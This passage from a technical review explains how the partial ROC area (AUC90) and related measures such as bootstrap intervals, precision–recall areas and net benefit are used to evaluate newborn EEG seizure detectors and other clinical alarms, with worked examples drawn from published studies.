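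Step 3 re-estimates the threshold each time because the original threshold is itself an estimate from the data, and the interval should reflect that. Dodd and Pepe also found that estimating the threshold from each sample gave a more precise partial area than using the true one. With 50 cases in each group and a limit of 10%, the standard error was about half as large. This surprised them, and they could not explain it. A likely reason is that the number of non-events above a fixed threshold varies from sample to sample, while an estimated threshold always has a tenth of them above it.

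Standard software doesn't resample patients by default. pROC resamples individual observations, so if each row of the data is a window, it treats neighbouring windows from the same baby as independent and the confidence interval is far too narrow. An evaluator has to write a loop that resamples patients and runs the package on each sample.

Two of pROC's defaults can bias such a loop. The package infers whether high or low scores indicate an event, so in a sample where the detector does worse than chance, it may reverse the scores and report a good result. pROC's *Frequently asked questions* therefore advises users who resample to set the direction themselves. pROC's implementation of McClish's formula also returns no value when the partial area is below that of random guessing. Dropping those samples would remove the worst results and push the interval upwards, so the package has an option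 to keep them.

Robin and colleagues find that 2,000 repetitions give a good estimate of only the first significant digit of the interval's limits, and they recommend 10,000 for the second.

Resampling the test patients also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of training data. Yousef (2013), in *Assessing classifiers in terms of the partial area under the ROC curve*, found that a classifier's true performance can change considerably with the data used to train it, even when the estimated variance of its partial area is small. A hospital buying a finished product can ignore this uncertainty because the software will stay as it is. But training two designs again on other babies could reverse which one performs better, so researchers testing a claim that one design is better would have to repeat the training as well.

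### A standard error for 18 babies

If researchers compute the partial AUC for each baby and then average the results, they can calculate the standard error without the bootstrap by dividing the standard deviation across babies by the square root of the number of babies. In a newborn study described below, the AUC90 values of 18 babies had a standard deviation of 8.1 points, so the standard error of the average is 8.1/√18, or 1.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about four points on either side of the average.

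Papers often print an average and a plus-or-minus sign without stating which of the two figures follows. The 8.1 measures how much the detector's performance varies from baby to baby, and the 1.9 measures how precisely the study estimated the average. Both matter to a ward, because a detector with a good average may still work poorly for some babies.

Halving the standard error requires four times as many babies. To bring it down to one point, the study would need about 66.

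This calculation assumes that the babies' values are roughly symmetrical around the average, which is doubtful when many are close to the maximum. The bootstrap avoids that assumption but tends to give slightly too narrow intervals when there are few patients. For a simple average over 18 babies, bootstrap intervals are about 10% narrower than the standard ones.

### Comparing detectors on the same patients

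When researchers test two detectors on the same babies, they should compare the detectors' scores baby by baby. A recording full of movement lowers both scores, and taking the difference between them removes much of this shared variation.

Suppose a second detector averages three points more than the first on the same 18 babies, with the same standard deviation of 8.1 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two sets of values. The differences for each baby then have a standard deviation of about 5.1 points, and their average has a standard error of 1.2. The 95% interval for the three-point advantage runs from about 0.5 to 5.5, excluding zero. If each detector had been tested on a different group of 18 babies, the standard error would be 2.7 and the interval would run from about −2.5 to 8.5.

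The separate intervals for the two averages, each about four points either way, overlap so much that a reader who sees only these results might conclude that the detectors are equally good. Papers that compare detectors should therefore report an interval for the difference.

For pooled windows, the bootstrap works in much the same way. In each repetition, the evaluator draws one set of patients, computes both detectors' partial areas on it and records the difference. MedCalc's guide illustrates this with two cancer markers measured in the same 200 patients. Both have a full AUC of 0.84, but their rescaled partial areas up to a false positive rate of 10% are 0.81 and 0.71. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.03 to 0.17. The corresponding gap in average sensitivity is 19 percentage points, with an interval from about 6 to 32.

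Several published formulas estimate the uncertainty of a partial area without resampling. McClish derived variances from bell curves fitted to the scores, for detectors tested on the same or different patients. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues developed a method for comparing partial areas under two correlated curves without assuming a shape for the scores. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2016) adapted an existing variance formula for statistics based on pairs. They also showed that the AUC and partial AUC can lead to different decisions about the same biomarkers.

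*Jackknife variance of the partial area under the empirical receiver operating characteristic curve* derives a clean formula for the variance, although MedCalc's guide states that none exists. The formula gives the result of leaving out one case at a time and measuring how much the partial area changes. In simulations, it had much less bias than the conventional estimate, and tests based on it came closer to the intended rate of false findings.

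These formulas suit studies in which each patient has one score, such as the highest score during a stay. When each patient has thousands of related windows, the formulas wrongly treat those windows as independent, as resampling windows does, so the patient bootstrap remains the better choice for most alarm detectors.

Dodd and Pepe also developed a regression method for testing whether the partial area depends on a patient's characteristics. They used it on blood samples from 240 men who later received a diagnosis of prostate cancer and 237 who did not. They modeled the odds that a man with cancer scored higher than a man without it, counting only the highest-scoring 40% of men without cancer. These odds rose by about 23% for each year closer to diagnosis with one version of the blood test, and by only 5% with the other. The same method could show whether a seizure detector performs worse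 in preterm babies at high specificity, a difference that a pooled partial area would hide.

### When the partial area has less statistical power

*The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial areas may have too little statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects a real difference. This seems plausible because they use less of the data, although the discarded part of the curve can contain more noise than information.

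Ma, Bandos and Gur (2015), in *On the use of partial area under the ROC curve for comparison*, studied pairs of tests whose curves do not cross. They found that whether the full or partial area has more power depends on the shape of the curves. When both curves bend smoothly from one corner to the other, widening the range often increases the difference between the areas more than proportionally, so the full AUC has more power. When the curves are close to straight lines, the partial area has more. Dodd and Pepe's simulated test, in which 30% of events are obvious and the rest are no different from non-events, has such a curve. After a steep start, it runs straight to the top right corner, and that stretch adds random variation but hardly any information.

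The curves of detectors X and Y cross. Their average sensitivities differ by eight percentage points at a limit of 5% but by only a quarter of a point at 10%, so a study using the wider limit would need an enormous number of patients to detect a difference.

In *Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves*, Wechsung and Konietschke used simulations to compare tests of the full AUC with tests of a two-way partial area. With 50 patients in each group and the same raw difference in area, the partial test detected the difference 47% of the time and the full test 27%. These results seem to favour restricting the area in general, but the largest possible two-way area was 0.32, compared with 1 for the full AUC, so the same raw difference was about three times as large relative to the maximum. The simulations also allowed false positive rates of up to 80%, so they provide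 little evidence about alarms.

The same paper also shows, more relevantly for alarms, that a bootstrap test can be too cautious when samples are small. With 30 patients in each group and a limit of 20%, the test produced a false finding only 0.9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 100 in each group, the rate was about 4%. A test this cautious will often miss real differences in small studies that use a narrow range.

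In real data, restricting the range can reveal a difference that the full AUC misses. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* cites a study that compared a computer with radiologists at distinguishing benign from malignant tumours on mammograms. The difference in full AUC was not significant (p = 0.21), but the difference in the area above 90% sensitivity was (p = 0.03).

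A low p-value for a partial AUC counts for less if researchers tried several ranges first. Wechsung and Konietschke tested three markers in 146 patients screened for prostate cancer, using the full AUC and four narrower ranges. The p-value fell from 0.38 for the full area to 0.015 for one of the ranges. Correcting for the five attempts raised the lowest p-value to 0.075.

A rough calculation before the study shows whether it will include enough babies to reliably detect a difference between two detectors. If the differences between the detectors have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, the study needs about 25 babies for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference and about 200 for the same chance of detecting a one-point difference.

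### Label errors among the highest scores

None of these methods corrects for mistakes in the specialists' marks. If a specialist overlooks a seizure that the detector finds, the seizure's windows count as false positives. Their very high scores put them at the top of the ranking of quiet windows, where the partial area is most sensitive to such mistakes.

Specialists agree well, but not perfectly, on when seizures occur in newborn EEG. *Interobserver agreement for neonatal seizure detection using multichannel EEG* (2015) reports on three experts who independently marked seizures in 4,066 hours of recordings from 70 newborns. Median agreement was 99.7% for EEG without seizures and 83.0% for seizures, and the experts disagreed more often about seizures shorter than 30 seconds. They did not agree on whether nine of the 70 babies had any seizures.

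With an error rate of only 0.3%, 30 of the example baby's 10,000 windows labelled quiet would really be seizure. If a detector gave all 30 very high scores, they would make up 3% of the 1,000 windows labelled quiet that fall within a 10% limit, and 30% of the 100 within a 1% limit.

If Detector X scores overlooked seizure windows just like other seizure windows, the overlooked ones lower its full AUC by only about 0.1 percentage points. Its average sensitivity falls by about 0.9 points at a limit of 10%, from 61.5% to 60.6%, and by about two points at a limit of 1%, from 20% to 18%, which is a tenth of its value. Even the drop at 10% is more than three times the gap between Detectors X and Y.

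The errors can also change which detector scores higher. A detector that finds subtle seizures the specialists overlooked is penalized for each one, while a detector that misses them is not. Testing more babies narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct the value it surrounds, because the number of errors grows in proportion to the data.

Uncertain seizure boundaries have a similar effect. If the detector flags an extra 16 seconds at each end of each of the baby's seven or so seizures, it adds 28 false positive windows, about as many as the overlooked seizures did.

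The opposite error, marking non-seizure EEG as seizure, mainly lowers sensitivity. If a tenth of the windows marked as seizure actually contained none, and Detector X scored them like other non-seizure windows, its average sensitivity up to a 10% false-positive rate would fall by nearly six points and its full AUC by four to five. This error therefore affects the two measures more evenly.

The most direct remedy is to have specialists look again at the highest-scoring quiet windows. For the example baby, they would review about 13 minutes of EEG at a limit of 1% and a little over two hours at 10%. The specialists should review the top windows from every detector in the comparison, without knowing which detector picked them. If they reviewed only one detector's windows, they would correct only the errors that count against it and give it an unfair advantage.

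If a second review is impossible, researchers can compute the partial area against each specialist's marks separately and report the range. Leaving out windows where the specialists disagree is worse, because these are often the hardest ones and every detector will look better without them.

Statisticians have also developed corrections for an imperfect reference. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis in the Presence of an Imperfect Reference Standard* (2026) estimates the ROC curve with a statistical model and repeats the whole estimation in every bootstrap sample, so the confidence interval includes the model's uncertainty. The accuracy of such a correction depends on the model's assumptions. At a limit of 1%, where a few dozen windows can change the result, reviewing the EEG again is more convincing.

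## How monitoring studies have used the measure

Most published AUC90 results come from one research group at University College Cork in Ireland. The group has tested a series of newborn seizure detectors on recordings from the same maternity hospital, so its papers show how AUC90 and the full AUC changed as the detectors improved.

### Why the Cork group reports AUC90

In *Neonatal Seizure Detection Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, O'Shea, Lightbody and colleagues (2017) reported AUC90 alongside the full AUC, as an earlier paper on the group's older detector had done. They reasoned that a clinically acceptable detector needs high specificity to limit false alarms. In a follow-up, *Investigating the Impact of CNN Depth on Neonatal Seizure Detection Performance*, O'Shea, Lightbody and colleagues (2018) added that staff usually monitor babies for several days, so even a modest hourly rate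 of false alarms adds up.

*Neonatal seizure detection from raw multi-channel EEG using a fully convolutional architecture* (O'Shea, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest justification for using AUC90. It calls AUC90 "a more clinically relevant performance measure" than the full AUC, since "low specificity would result in unwanted false alarms". None of the three papers explains why the range stops at 90% specificity rather than 95% or 99%.

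### Results on the same 18 babies

All three papers used about 834 hours of EEG from 18 full-term babies, who had 1,389 seizures between them. Seizures filled about 9% of the recordings. The researchers trained each detector on 17 babies and tested it on the remaining one. They repeated this for each baby and averaged the 18 results.

The older detector, an updated version of the one in the first section's example, uses a support vector machine to classify hand-designed features. The newer detectors are neural networks that learn features directly from the raw EEG.

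The six-layer 2017 network barely changed the average AUC90, which went from 82.6% to 82.9%, but results for individual babies changed a great deal. One baby's AUC90 rose from 61.7% to 85.3%, while another's fell from 89.0% to 70.6%. The network's full AUC was higher for ten babies, lower for six and tied for two. Its AUC90 was higher for nine babies and lower for the other nine.

The 2018 paper described an 11-layer network whose extra layers let it recognise patterns up to 6.6 seconds long, compared with 1.5 seconds for the six-layer network. According to the abstract, it "significantly outperforms" the shallower detectors and raises AUC90 from 82.6% to 86.8%. The paper's table gives 82.9% for the older detector, which makes the gain slightly smaller.

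The table also lists each baby's AUC90, which rose with the deeper network for 14 babies and fell for four. Two babies, with gains of 20 and 30 points, account for about 70% of the total improvement. A paired 95% confidence interval calculated from these values runs from about −0.4 to 8.4 points, which just includes zero. A rank-based test, which two extreme values cannot dominate, gives a p-value of about 0.03. The deeper network is probably better, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

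Averaging the outputs of the two detectors raised AUC90 further, to 87.6%. O'Shea and colleagues compared different weights on the test babies, so this figure is probably a little too high. They suggest choosing the weights on separate data in future.

The 2020 paper compared the older detector with two networks. The first examines one EEG channel at a time, so it can learn only from seizures that specialists have marked channel by channel. This marking takes so much work that it existed for only 617 of the 4,503 minutes of seizure. The second network examines all eight channels at once and needs only the start and end of each seizure, so it could learn from the full recordings, which gave it over 40 times as much EEG as the first.

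| | Older detector | Single-channel network | Eight-channel network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUC | 96.6% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| AUC90 | 82.9% | 86.9% | 88.2% |

The previous section's example of a standard error for 18 babies uses the eight-channel network's AUC90 values.

### What scale the Cork values are on

None of these papers states whether AUC90 is the average sensitivity (the raw area divided by 0.1) or McClish's rescaled value, but the results for individual babies show which it is.

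In the 2018 paper, the AUC90 for the second baby must be the partial area divided by 0.1, which is the average sensitivity at specificities above 90%, rather than McClish's rescaled value. The 11-layer network had a full AUC of 99.71%, which is 0.29 percentage points short of perfect, and an AUC90 of 97.12%. If AUC90 is the average sensitivity, the shortfall at specificities above 90% is a tenth of 2.88 points, or 0.288, which just fits within the total. If AUC90 were McClish's value, the average sensitivity would be 94.5% and the shortfall in this range alone would be 0.55 points, which is more than the shortfall of the whole curve.

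The same check works for Daly and colleagues, whose best detector had a full AUC of 98.3% and an AUC90 of 86.7%. If the AUC90 were on McClish's scale, the high-specificity range would be missing 2.5 points of area, more than the 1.7 points missing from the whole curve. So their AUC90 values are also average sensitivities, and the 79.0% in the first section means the detector flagged 79% of seizure windows on average across the range.

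### Where the remaining errors are

With the scale known, one can split the area that each detector in the 2020 paper lacks into two parts.

| | Older detector | Single-channel network | Eight-channel network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area missing from the full AUC, in points | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Part missing at specificity above 90% | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Share of the total | 50% | 69% | 79% |
| Average sensitivity at specificity below 90% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

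Half of the older detector's missing area was at specificities above 90%, although this range is only a tenth of the graph. For the eight-channel network, the share was about four-fifths. The network already flagged nearly every seizure window at lower specificities, so it had little room to improve there.

Most of the progress had also come from those lower specificities. The full AUC rose by 1.9 points from the older detector to the eight-channel network, but only about 0.5 of those points came from the range that AUC90 covers. The 56% relative improvement in the paper's abstract means that the network removed 56% of the area above the older detector's ROC curve. The same calculation for AUC90 gives 31%.

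The full AUC of the single-channel networks rose from 97.6% in the 2018 paper to 98.1% in the 2020 paper, while AUC90 stayed at about 86.9%. Almost all of the improvement was at settings that produce more false alarms than a ward would accept.

A reader who has only the full AUC can still work out limits for AUC90. The lowest possible value is the one that puts all the missing area at high specificity:

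lowest AUC90 = 1 − 10 × (1 − AUC)

AUC90 can't be higher than the full AUC, because sensitivity never falls as the false positive rate rises. The full AUC also sets a lower limit, but the range between the two is often too wide to be useful. O'Shea and colleagues also tested the eight-channel network on 79 babies from Helsinki and reported a full AUC of 95.6% but no AUC90, which could be anywhere from 56% to 95.6%.

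### More data or a better design

Daly and colleagues used AUC90 to judge whether researchers should focus on collecting more recordings or improving the network. They trained the eight-channel network from the 2020 paper and a newer design on each of two sets of recordings, then tested all four combinations on the same 78 babies.

They also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity at every threshold. Random guessing has an expected score equal to the prevalence, which is 1.3% here, and perfect detection scores 100%.

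| Design | Training data | Full AUC | AUC90 | Precision–recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 112 hours | 92.6% | 62.8% | 24.2% |
| Older | 889 hours | 95.4% | 79.0% | 47.3% |
| Newer | 112 hours | 96.3% | 72.3% | 30.4% |
| Newer | 889 hours | 98.3% | 86.7% | 61.4% |

Improving the design helped more than adding data when measured by the full AUC. Compared with the weakest combination of design and training set, the newer design removed 50% of the missing area and the larger training set removed 38%. The order reversed under AUC90, where the newer design removed 26% and the larger training set 44%. The larger training set also helped more when measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. A hospital or company concerned mainly with false alarms would therefore have invested in the less useful change if it had looked only at the full AUC.

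The 889 hours may have helped because they matched the test recordings better, not just because there were more of them. They came from the same Cork hospital as the test recordings, while the 112 hours came from Helsinki, so the larger set was closer to the test in equipment, electrode placement and specialists.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that the match mattered a good deal. Daly and colleagues ran the newer design, trained on the Helsinki recordings, on 169 hours of unmarked EEG from Cork. They discarded the 1.5% that looked most like seizure, labelled the rest as seizure-free, and retrained the network with it. AUC90 rose from 72.3% to 78.3%, although the network had seen no additional seizures. This closed about 40% of the gap to the network trained on 889 hours.

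The full AUC rose by half a point, from 96.3% to 96.8%. A six-point gain in AUC90 adds 0.6 points to the full area, so the whole improvement was at high specificity, within rounding. This makes sense if the network had learned what harmless EEG looks like at this hospital and stopped giving it very high scores.

All of these differences rest on 23 babies with seizures. The paper's significance tests for the full AUC use the number of datapoints, not babies, as the sample size, so they overstate how certain the results are.

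### Comparing AUC90 between studies

The same eight-channel design, trained on essentially the same recordings, scored 88.2% in the 2020 paper and 79.0% in Daly and colleagues' test. The gap comes from differences between the tests, not from a worse detector. The 2020 figure averages results from 18 babies, all of whom had seizures, so each baby's curve could use its own thresholds. The later test used other babies, most of whom had no seizures, and scored all their datapoints together.

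The choice of test babies can affect AUC90 even within one study. Daly and colleagues also compared their newer design, trained on the Helsinki data, with a publicly available detector. Because that detector is very slow, they used a random sample of only five babies with seizures. The public detector had an AUC90 of 71.3% and the newer design 84.9%. With the same training, the newer design had scored 72.3% on all 78 babies. Changing the test babies thus moved its AUC90 by nearly 13 points, more than three times the gain from adding five layers in 2018.

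Comparing AUC90 values from different papers is a poor way to tell which detector is better. Comparisons within a paper, on the same babies, are much more reliable.

### Alarm counts at equal performance

The Cork papers also compare detectors by fixing either the sensitivity or the false alarm rate and reporting the other.

*Toward a Personalized Real-Time Diagnosis in Neonatal Seizure Detection* (Temko, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) described a detector that adapts to each baby without a specialist having to mark any EEG. A general detector first estimates how likely each stretch of the new baby's EEG is to be seizure. A second classifier uses those estimates to adjust its model of that baby's seizure and non-seizure EEG, and the software combines the two outputs. At a seizure detection rate of 70%, this approach reduced false alarms from 0.4 to 0.2 an hour.

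| Source | Held equal | Earlier detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temko and colleagues, 2017 | 70% seizure detection rate | 0.4 false alarms an hour | 0.2 false alarms an hour |
| O'Shea and colleagues, 2018 | 0.25 false alarms an hour | 70% of seizure time | 81% of seizure time |
| Daly and colleagues, 2024 | 0.33 false alarms an hour | 43.6% of seizures | 60.3% of seizures |

These figures are easier to use on a ward than AUC90. In the 2018 paper, AUC90 rose by four points, which means little to a nurse, while the share of seizure time detected at six false alarms a day rose by 11 points.

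They also cover a stricter range than AUC90 does. The detector that Temko and colleagues assessed in 2011 produced one false alarm an hour at 90% specificity. If later versions are similar, rates of 0.2 to 0.4 false alarms an hour correspond to specificities well above 90%. Much of the AUC90 range would then lie at settings that the Cork researchers do not use for comparisons.

The earlier detector is the same support vector machine system in the 2018 and 2024 rows, but its results look very different. One reason is that the 2018 result is based on seizure time and the 2024 result on the number of seizures, so missing many short seizures lowers the 2024 result more. The babies also differed. A randomised trial of this system, *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition*, instead measured how well clinical teams recognised seizures.

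The review *Current Status and Future Directions of Neuromonitoring With Emerging Technologies* reports an AUC90 of 86.3% and a full AUC of 97.5% for another version from the 2017 adaptation study. This version was trained on a few minutes of the test baby's own EEG, marked by a specialist, which staff could not have when monitoring begins. A year later, the 11-layer network did about as well on the same 18 babies without training on any of their EEG.

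### Two networks with nearly the same AUC

In *Scaling convolutional neural networks achieves expert-level seizure detection in neonatal EEG*, Hogan, Mathieson and colleagues (2024) criticised the field's dependence on the full AUC but did not adopt AUC90. They trained five networks, with from about 39,000 to about 21 million adjustable parameters, on recordings from 202 babies. They then tested the networks on two sets of babies not used in development, 51 from Cork and 79 from Helsinki.

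On the Helsinki recordings, the smallest network had an AUC of 0.980 and the largest 0.982. The largest produced 0.46 false alarms an hour, about a tenth as many as the smallest. Hogan and colleagues present this as an example of how the AUC obscures false positives.

The example is weaker than it looks because it does not compare the networks at equal sensitivity. Both used a threshold of 0.5, which can be stricter for one network than for another. In the paper's analysis, the best threshold for the largest network on these recordings was 0.3, so 0.5 was strict for that network, which missed 27% of seizure windows. Some of the tenfold difference may therefore come from the choice of threshold rather than from better separation of seizures from other EEG.

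AUC90 would have avoided this problem because it does not depend on any one threshold. Given only the full AUCs, the smallest network's AUC90 could be anywhere from 80% to 98% and the largest network's from 82% to 98%, so the two might differ greatly at high specificity or hardly at all.

The largest network's results on the two sets of babies show something that AUC90 would have missed.

| | Cork | Helsinki |
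|---|---|---|
| Babies | 51 | 79 |
| Hours of EEG | 2,548 | 112 |
| Full AUC | 0.996 | 0.982 |
| Sensitivity | 88.9% | 72.9% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Precision | 62.0% | 84.9% |
| False alarms per hour | 0.36 | 0.46 |

The network had higher sensitivity, specificity and AUC in Cork than in Helsinki, but much lower precision, because seizures were rarer in the Cork recordings. The published figures imply that seizures took up about 1.5% of the Cork recordings and 10% of the Helsinki ones. At Cork's seizure prevalence, the Helsinki sensitivity and specificity would have given a precision of only about 42%.

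A full AUC of 0.996 means that AUC90 in Cork must have been at least 96%, well above the Cork group's best average of 88.2%. But 38% of the time the network flagged was not seizure, and it raised nearly nine false alarms a day for each baby. A 10% limit on the false positive rate is therefore too loose to be very informative for a detector this good. With a 1% limit, the same AUC guarantees an average sensitivity of only 60%, so a stricter partial area could still separate good detectors from excellent ones.

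These figures are also somewhat flattering, because they leave out EEG on which the three specialists disagreed.

Hogan and colleagues used a partial area under the precision–recall curve. They excluded sensitivities below 50% because a detector that misses most seizure activity has no clinical use and that end of the curve is sensitive to outliers. They doubled the remaining area so that a perfect detector scores 1. The largest network scored 0.70 in Cork and 0.79 in Helsinki. Unlike AUC90, this measure sets a minimum sensitivity. It also responds to precision, but it rises when seizures are more common, as the two values show.

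The paper's claim of expert-level performance is based on a different test, in which the researchers replaced each of the three specialists in turn with the network and measured how much the agreement within the group changed. In Cork, agreement fell by 0.094 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.189 to a rise of 0.005. Because the interval includes zero, they concluded that the network was equivalent to an expert. This rule is lenient because a study with fewer babies has a wider interval, which makes it easier to pass. The interval here also includes a substantial loss of agreement. The smallest network clearly failed, with a fall of 0.424.

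### The case for correlation measures

Kljajic and colleagues then compared the measures themselves, using specialists' marks from the same Cork and Helsinki babies and simulated marks for which they knew the truth. In the simulation described in the first section, making seizures rarer did not change the AUC, but it lowered the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is used for yes-or-no decisions, and Pearson's correlation, its counterpart for continuous scores.

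They did not test the partial area, but it can be calculated for a single operating point at 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If a straight line joins that point to the bottom-left corner of the ROC plot, AUC90 is 45% however rare seizures are. At the same point, the Matthews coefficient falls from 0.80 when half the samples are seizure to 0.35 when there are 50 seizure-free samples for each seizure sample. Restricting the range of the ROC curve therefore does not make the measure reflect prevalence.

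This sensitivity to prevalence is useful if the test recordings resemble the ward, but it can mislead if they do not. Hogan and colleagues' largest network had a slightly higher Matthews coefficient in Helsinki (0.764) than in Cork (0.739), although both its sensitivity and its specificity were higher in Cork. At Helsinki's prevalence, the Cork sensitivity and specificity would have given a coefficient of about 0.90. The Matthews coefficient also describes only one threshold, so a poor choice of threshold can make a good detector look bad.

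Kljajic and colleagues recommend four things:

- at least one of the two correlation measures;
- sensitivity, specificity, precision and its counterpart for negative results, the share of unflagged samples that are truly seizure-free;
- a test of whether the detector agrees with specialists as well as they agree with one another;
- all of these results on recordings that the developers kept separate.

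Listing sensitivity, specificity and precision separately solves most of the problem with the Matthews coefficient, because a reader can recalculate precision for another prevalence.

The comparison with specialists used 116 simulated datasets, each with 30 raters, of whom between one and 29 were experts, to check which tests could tell the experts from the others. The best was a version of the replacement test, with an accuracy between 0.96 and 0.99 after weighting. A test that compared raters pair by pair using the AUC scored at most 0.69, barely above the 0.66 that passing every rater would have scored. The same pairwise test did equally badly with the Matthews coefficient, so its low score is not evidence against the AUC in particular.

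The paper recommends much the same measures as the earlier one used. Its recommendations do not come from a neutral body, because two of its four researchers, Hogan and O'Toole, work for CergenX, the company behind Hogan's detector. However, the simulations are simple enough to check, and the code is public.

### Seizures in older patients and other alarms

Studies of seizure detection in older patients often report alarm counts. *Automated Epileptic Seizure Detection Based on Wearable ECG and PPG* describes detecting seizures in hospital from heart signals. It varies the threshold as for an ROC curve but plots sensitivity against false alarms per hour, which it describes as more meaningful than the false positive rate. An alarm counts as correct only if it sounds between 30 seconds before the seizure's start and 90 seconds after it, so an alarm late in a long seizure does not count as correct.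 False alarms within a minute of each other count as one.

*Automatic seizure detection based on imaged-EEG signals through fully convolutional networks* reports an average specificity of 99.6% on one set of recordings, with a precision of 62.7% and a sensitivity of 58.3%. More helpfully, it also reports how many patients had a tolerable number of false alarms. In that set, 92% of patients had fewer than 0.5 an hour, and in a second set, 80% had fewer than one an hour. An average over patients would have hidden the minority with more frequent false alarms.

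Some studies choose their settings with measures that penalize false positives much less than AUC90 does. *Montage-guided fusion network for long-term scalp electroencephalography seizure detection* chose its alarm processing by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy is higher for 85% sensitivity with 90% specificity (87.5%) than for 70% sensitivity with 99% specificity (84.5%), although the first setting flags ten times as much seizure-free EEG. The paper does report false alarms per hour for the final detector.

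The closest counterpart to AUC90 for alarm events is the area under the event curve in the *CMEpiNet* paper. None of the studies listed below on sepsis, ward deterioration or heart rhythm alarms limited the ROC area to a fixed range of specificity.

| Alarm | Source | One test | Measure and scale | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn seizures | O'Shea and colleagues | 8-second window, averaged over babies | AUC90 as average sensitivity, 0–100% | Specificity above 90% |
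| Newborn seizures | Daly and colleagues | 16-second window | AUC90 as average sensitivity, 0–100% | Specificity above 90% |
| Newborn seizures | Hogan and colleagues | 16-second window | Partial precision–recall area, doubled, 0–1 | Sensitivity above 50% |
| Epileptic seizures | *Automated Epileptic Seizure Detection Based on Wearable ECG and PPG* | Alarm event | Sensitivity against false alarms per hour | None |
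| Epileptic seizures | *CMEpiNet* | Alarm event | Area under the event curve | A maximum number of false alarms per hour |
| Sepsis | Tuttle and colleagues | Hospital stay or single prediction | Full AUC, 0–1 | None |
| Sepsis | Gupta and colleagues | Hour or patient | Sensitivity and specificity | One threshold, 0.5 |
| Ward deterioration | Ratigan and colleagues | Scored case | Measure based on part of the ROC curve | Minimum precision and maximum number of alarms |
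| Heart rhythm alarms | Clifford and colleagues | Monitor alarm | Score out of 100, silenced true alarms counted five times | One setting |

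## When the partial area picks the wrong detector

Ranking detectors by partial area doesn't account for how harmful a missed event is relative to a false alarm. When two ROC curves cross, the better detector can depend on that relative harm.

Detectors C and D, from the discussion of two-way limits, are an example. Detector C has the larger partial area, but Detector D catches more events at a false positive rate of 10%.

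Suppose a hospital tests both detectors on 2,000 patient-shifts (one patient monitored for one shift), of which 100 bring a deterioration. Detector C finds 65 of the 100 with, say, no false alarms. Detector D at its 10% setting finds 80 but raises 190 false alarms, or about 13 for each extra patient found. The hospital should install Detector D if it considers a missed deterioration as bad as 20 false alarms, but Detector C if it considers a miss only as bad as ten, and Detector C has the larger partial area in both cases.

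### What a minimum specificity leaves out

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reject the partial AUC for this kind of reason in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They assessed 32 measures for models that estimate the probability of a medical event, and set two requirements. First, a measure should be "proper", which means that a model with wrong probabilities can't be expected to score better than one with the correct probabilities. Second, it should describe either purely statistical performance or the value of the resulting decisions. A measure of decision value must also weigh the harms of false positives and false negatives.

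Seventeen measures met both requirements. The partial AUC met only the first, because its limit on specificity accounts for the harm of false alarms without quantifying it.

Van Calster and colleagues also argue that a minimum specificity has no fixed meaning, because what is tolerable depends on prevalence and sensitivity. In the first section's example, lowering detector A's threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 catches 30 more seizure windows but falsely flags 600 more quiet ones, or 20 for each seizure window gained. Lowering it further to 0.2 catches 16 more and falsely flags another 3,000, or 188 for each. Stopping at 0.4, where specificity is 90%, makes sense if missing a seizure window is as bad as falsely flagging 20 to 188 quiet ones. For babies with only five quiet windows per seizure window, the range at the same specificity is 2 to 19.

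The partial area is easy to explain as an average sensitivity, and Dodd and Pepe showed that it also has a meaning in terms of pairs. The complaint by Van Calster and colleagues that restricting the area loses the AUC's intuitive meaning is therefore less convincing than the others.

### Net benefit

The alternative that Van Calster and colleagues favour is net benefit, which subtracts false positives from true positives after weighting them by their relative harm:

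net benefit = TP/n − w × FP/n

Here n is the number of patients tested and w is the harm of a false positive divided by the benefit of a true positive. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, w is 1/20. Since w = t/(1 − t), the risk threshold t is 1/21, so staff should get an alarm for any patient whose risk is at least 4.8%.

The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patient-shifts for the two detectors and for two simple policies that any useful detector must beat.

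| | Deteriorations found | False alarms | Net benefit if a miss equals 10 false alarms | Net benefit if a miss equals 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm for everyone | 100 | 1,900 | −45 | 2.5 |
| Detector C | 65 | 0 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Detector D | 80 | 190 | 30.5 | 35.3 |

A net benefit of 35.3 means that using Detector D is as useful as finding 35.3 deteriorations per 1,000 patient-shifts without any false alarms. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so staff who disagree about the harm of a miss can each find the value that matches their own view. The curves for the two detectors cross where a miss is as harmful as about 13 false alarms.

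Van Calster and colleagues use ADNEX as their example, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40% for choosing more extensive surgery. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, a threshold of 10% flagged 414 of the cancers and 164 benign tumours. The net benefit was 0.44 per woman, only slightly more than the 0.43 from giving every woman the more extensive surgery. The AUC of 0.91 does not show how small that gain is.

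For alarms, net benefit has the same weakness as the cost limits discussed earlier, because it assumes that the hundredth false alarm of a shift does no more harm than the first. It also needs a sensible unit for counting false alarms. If each eight-second window counts as one test, a ten-minute false alarm is treated as 75 times as harmful as one lasting a single window, although each interrupts the nurse once.

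Researchers sometimes calculate net benefit and then ignore it when setting the threshold. *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children*, published in 2026, reports decision curves but uses a threshold chosen to give at least 80% sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues object to such rules because the same minimum sensitivity can require very different thresholds, depending on specificity and prevalence.

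### Calibration

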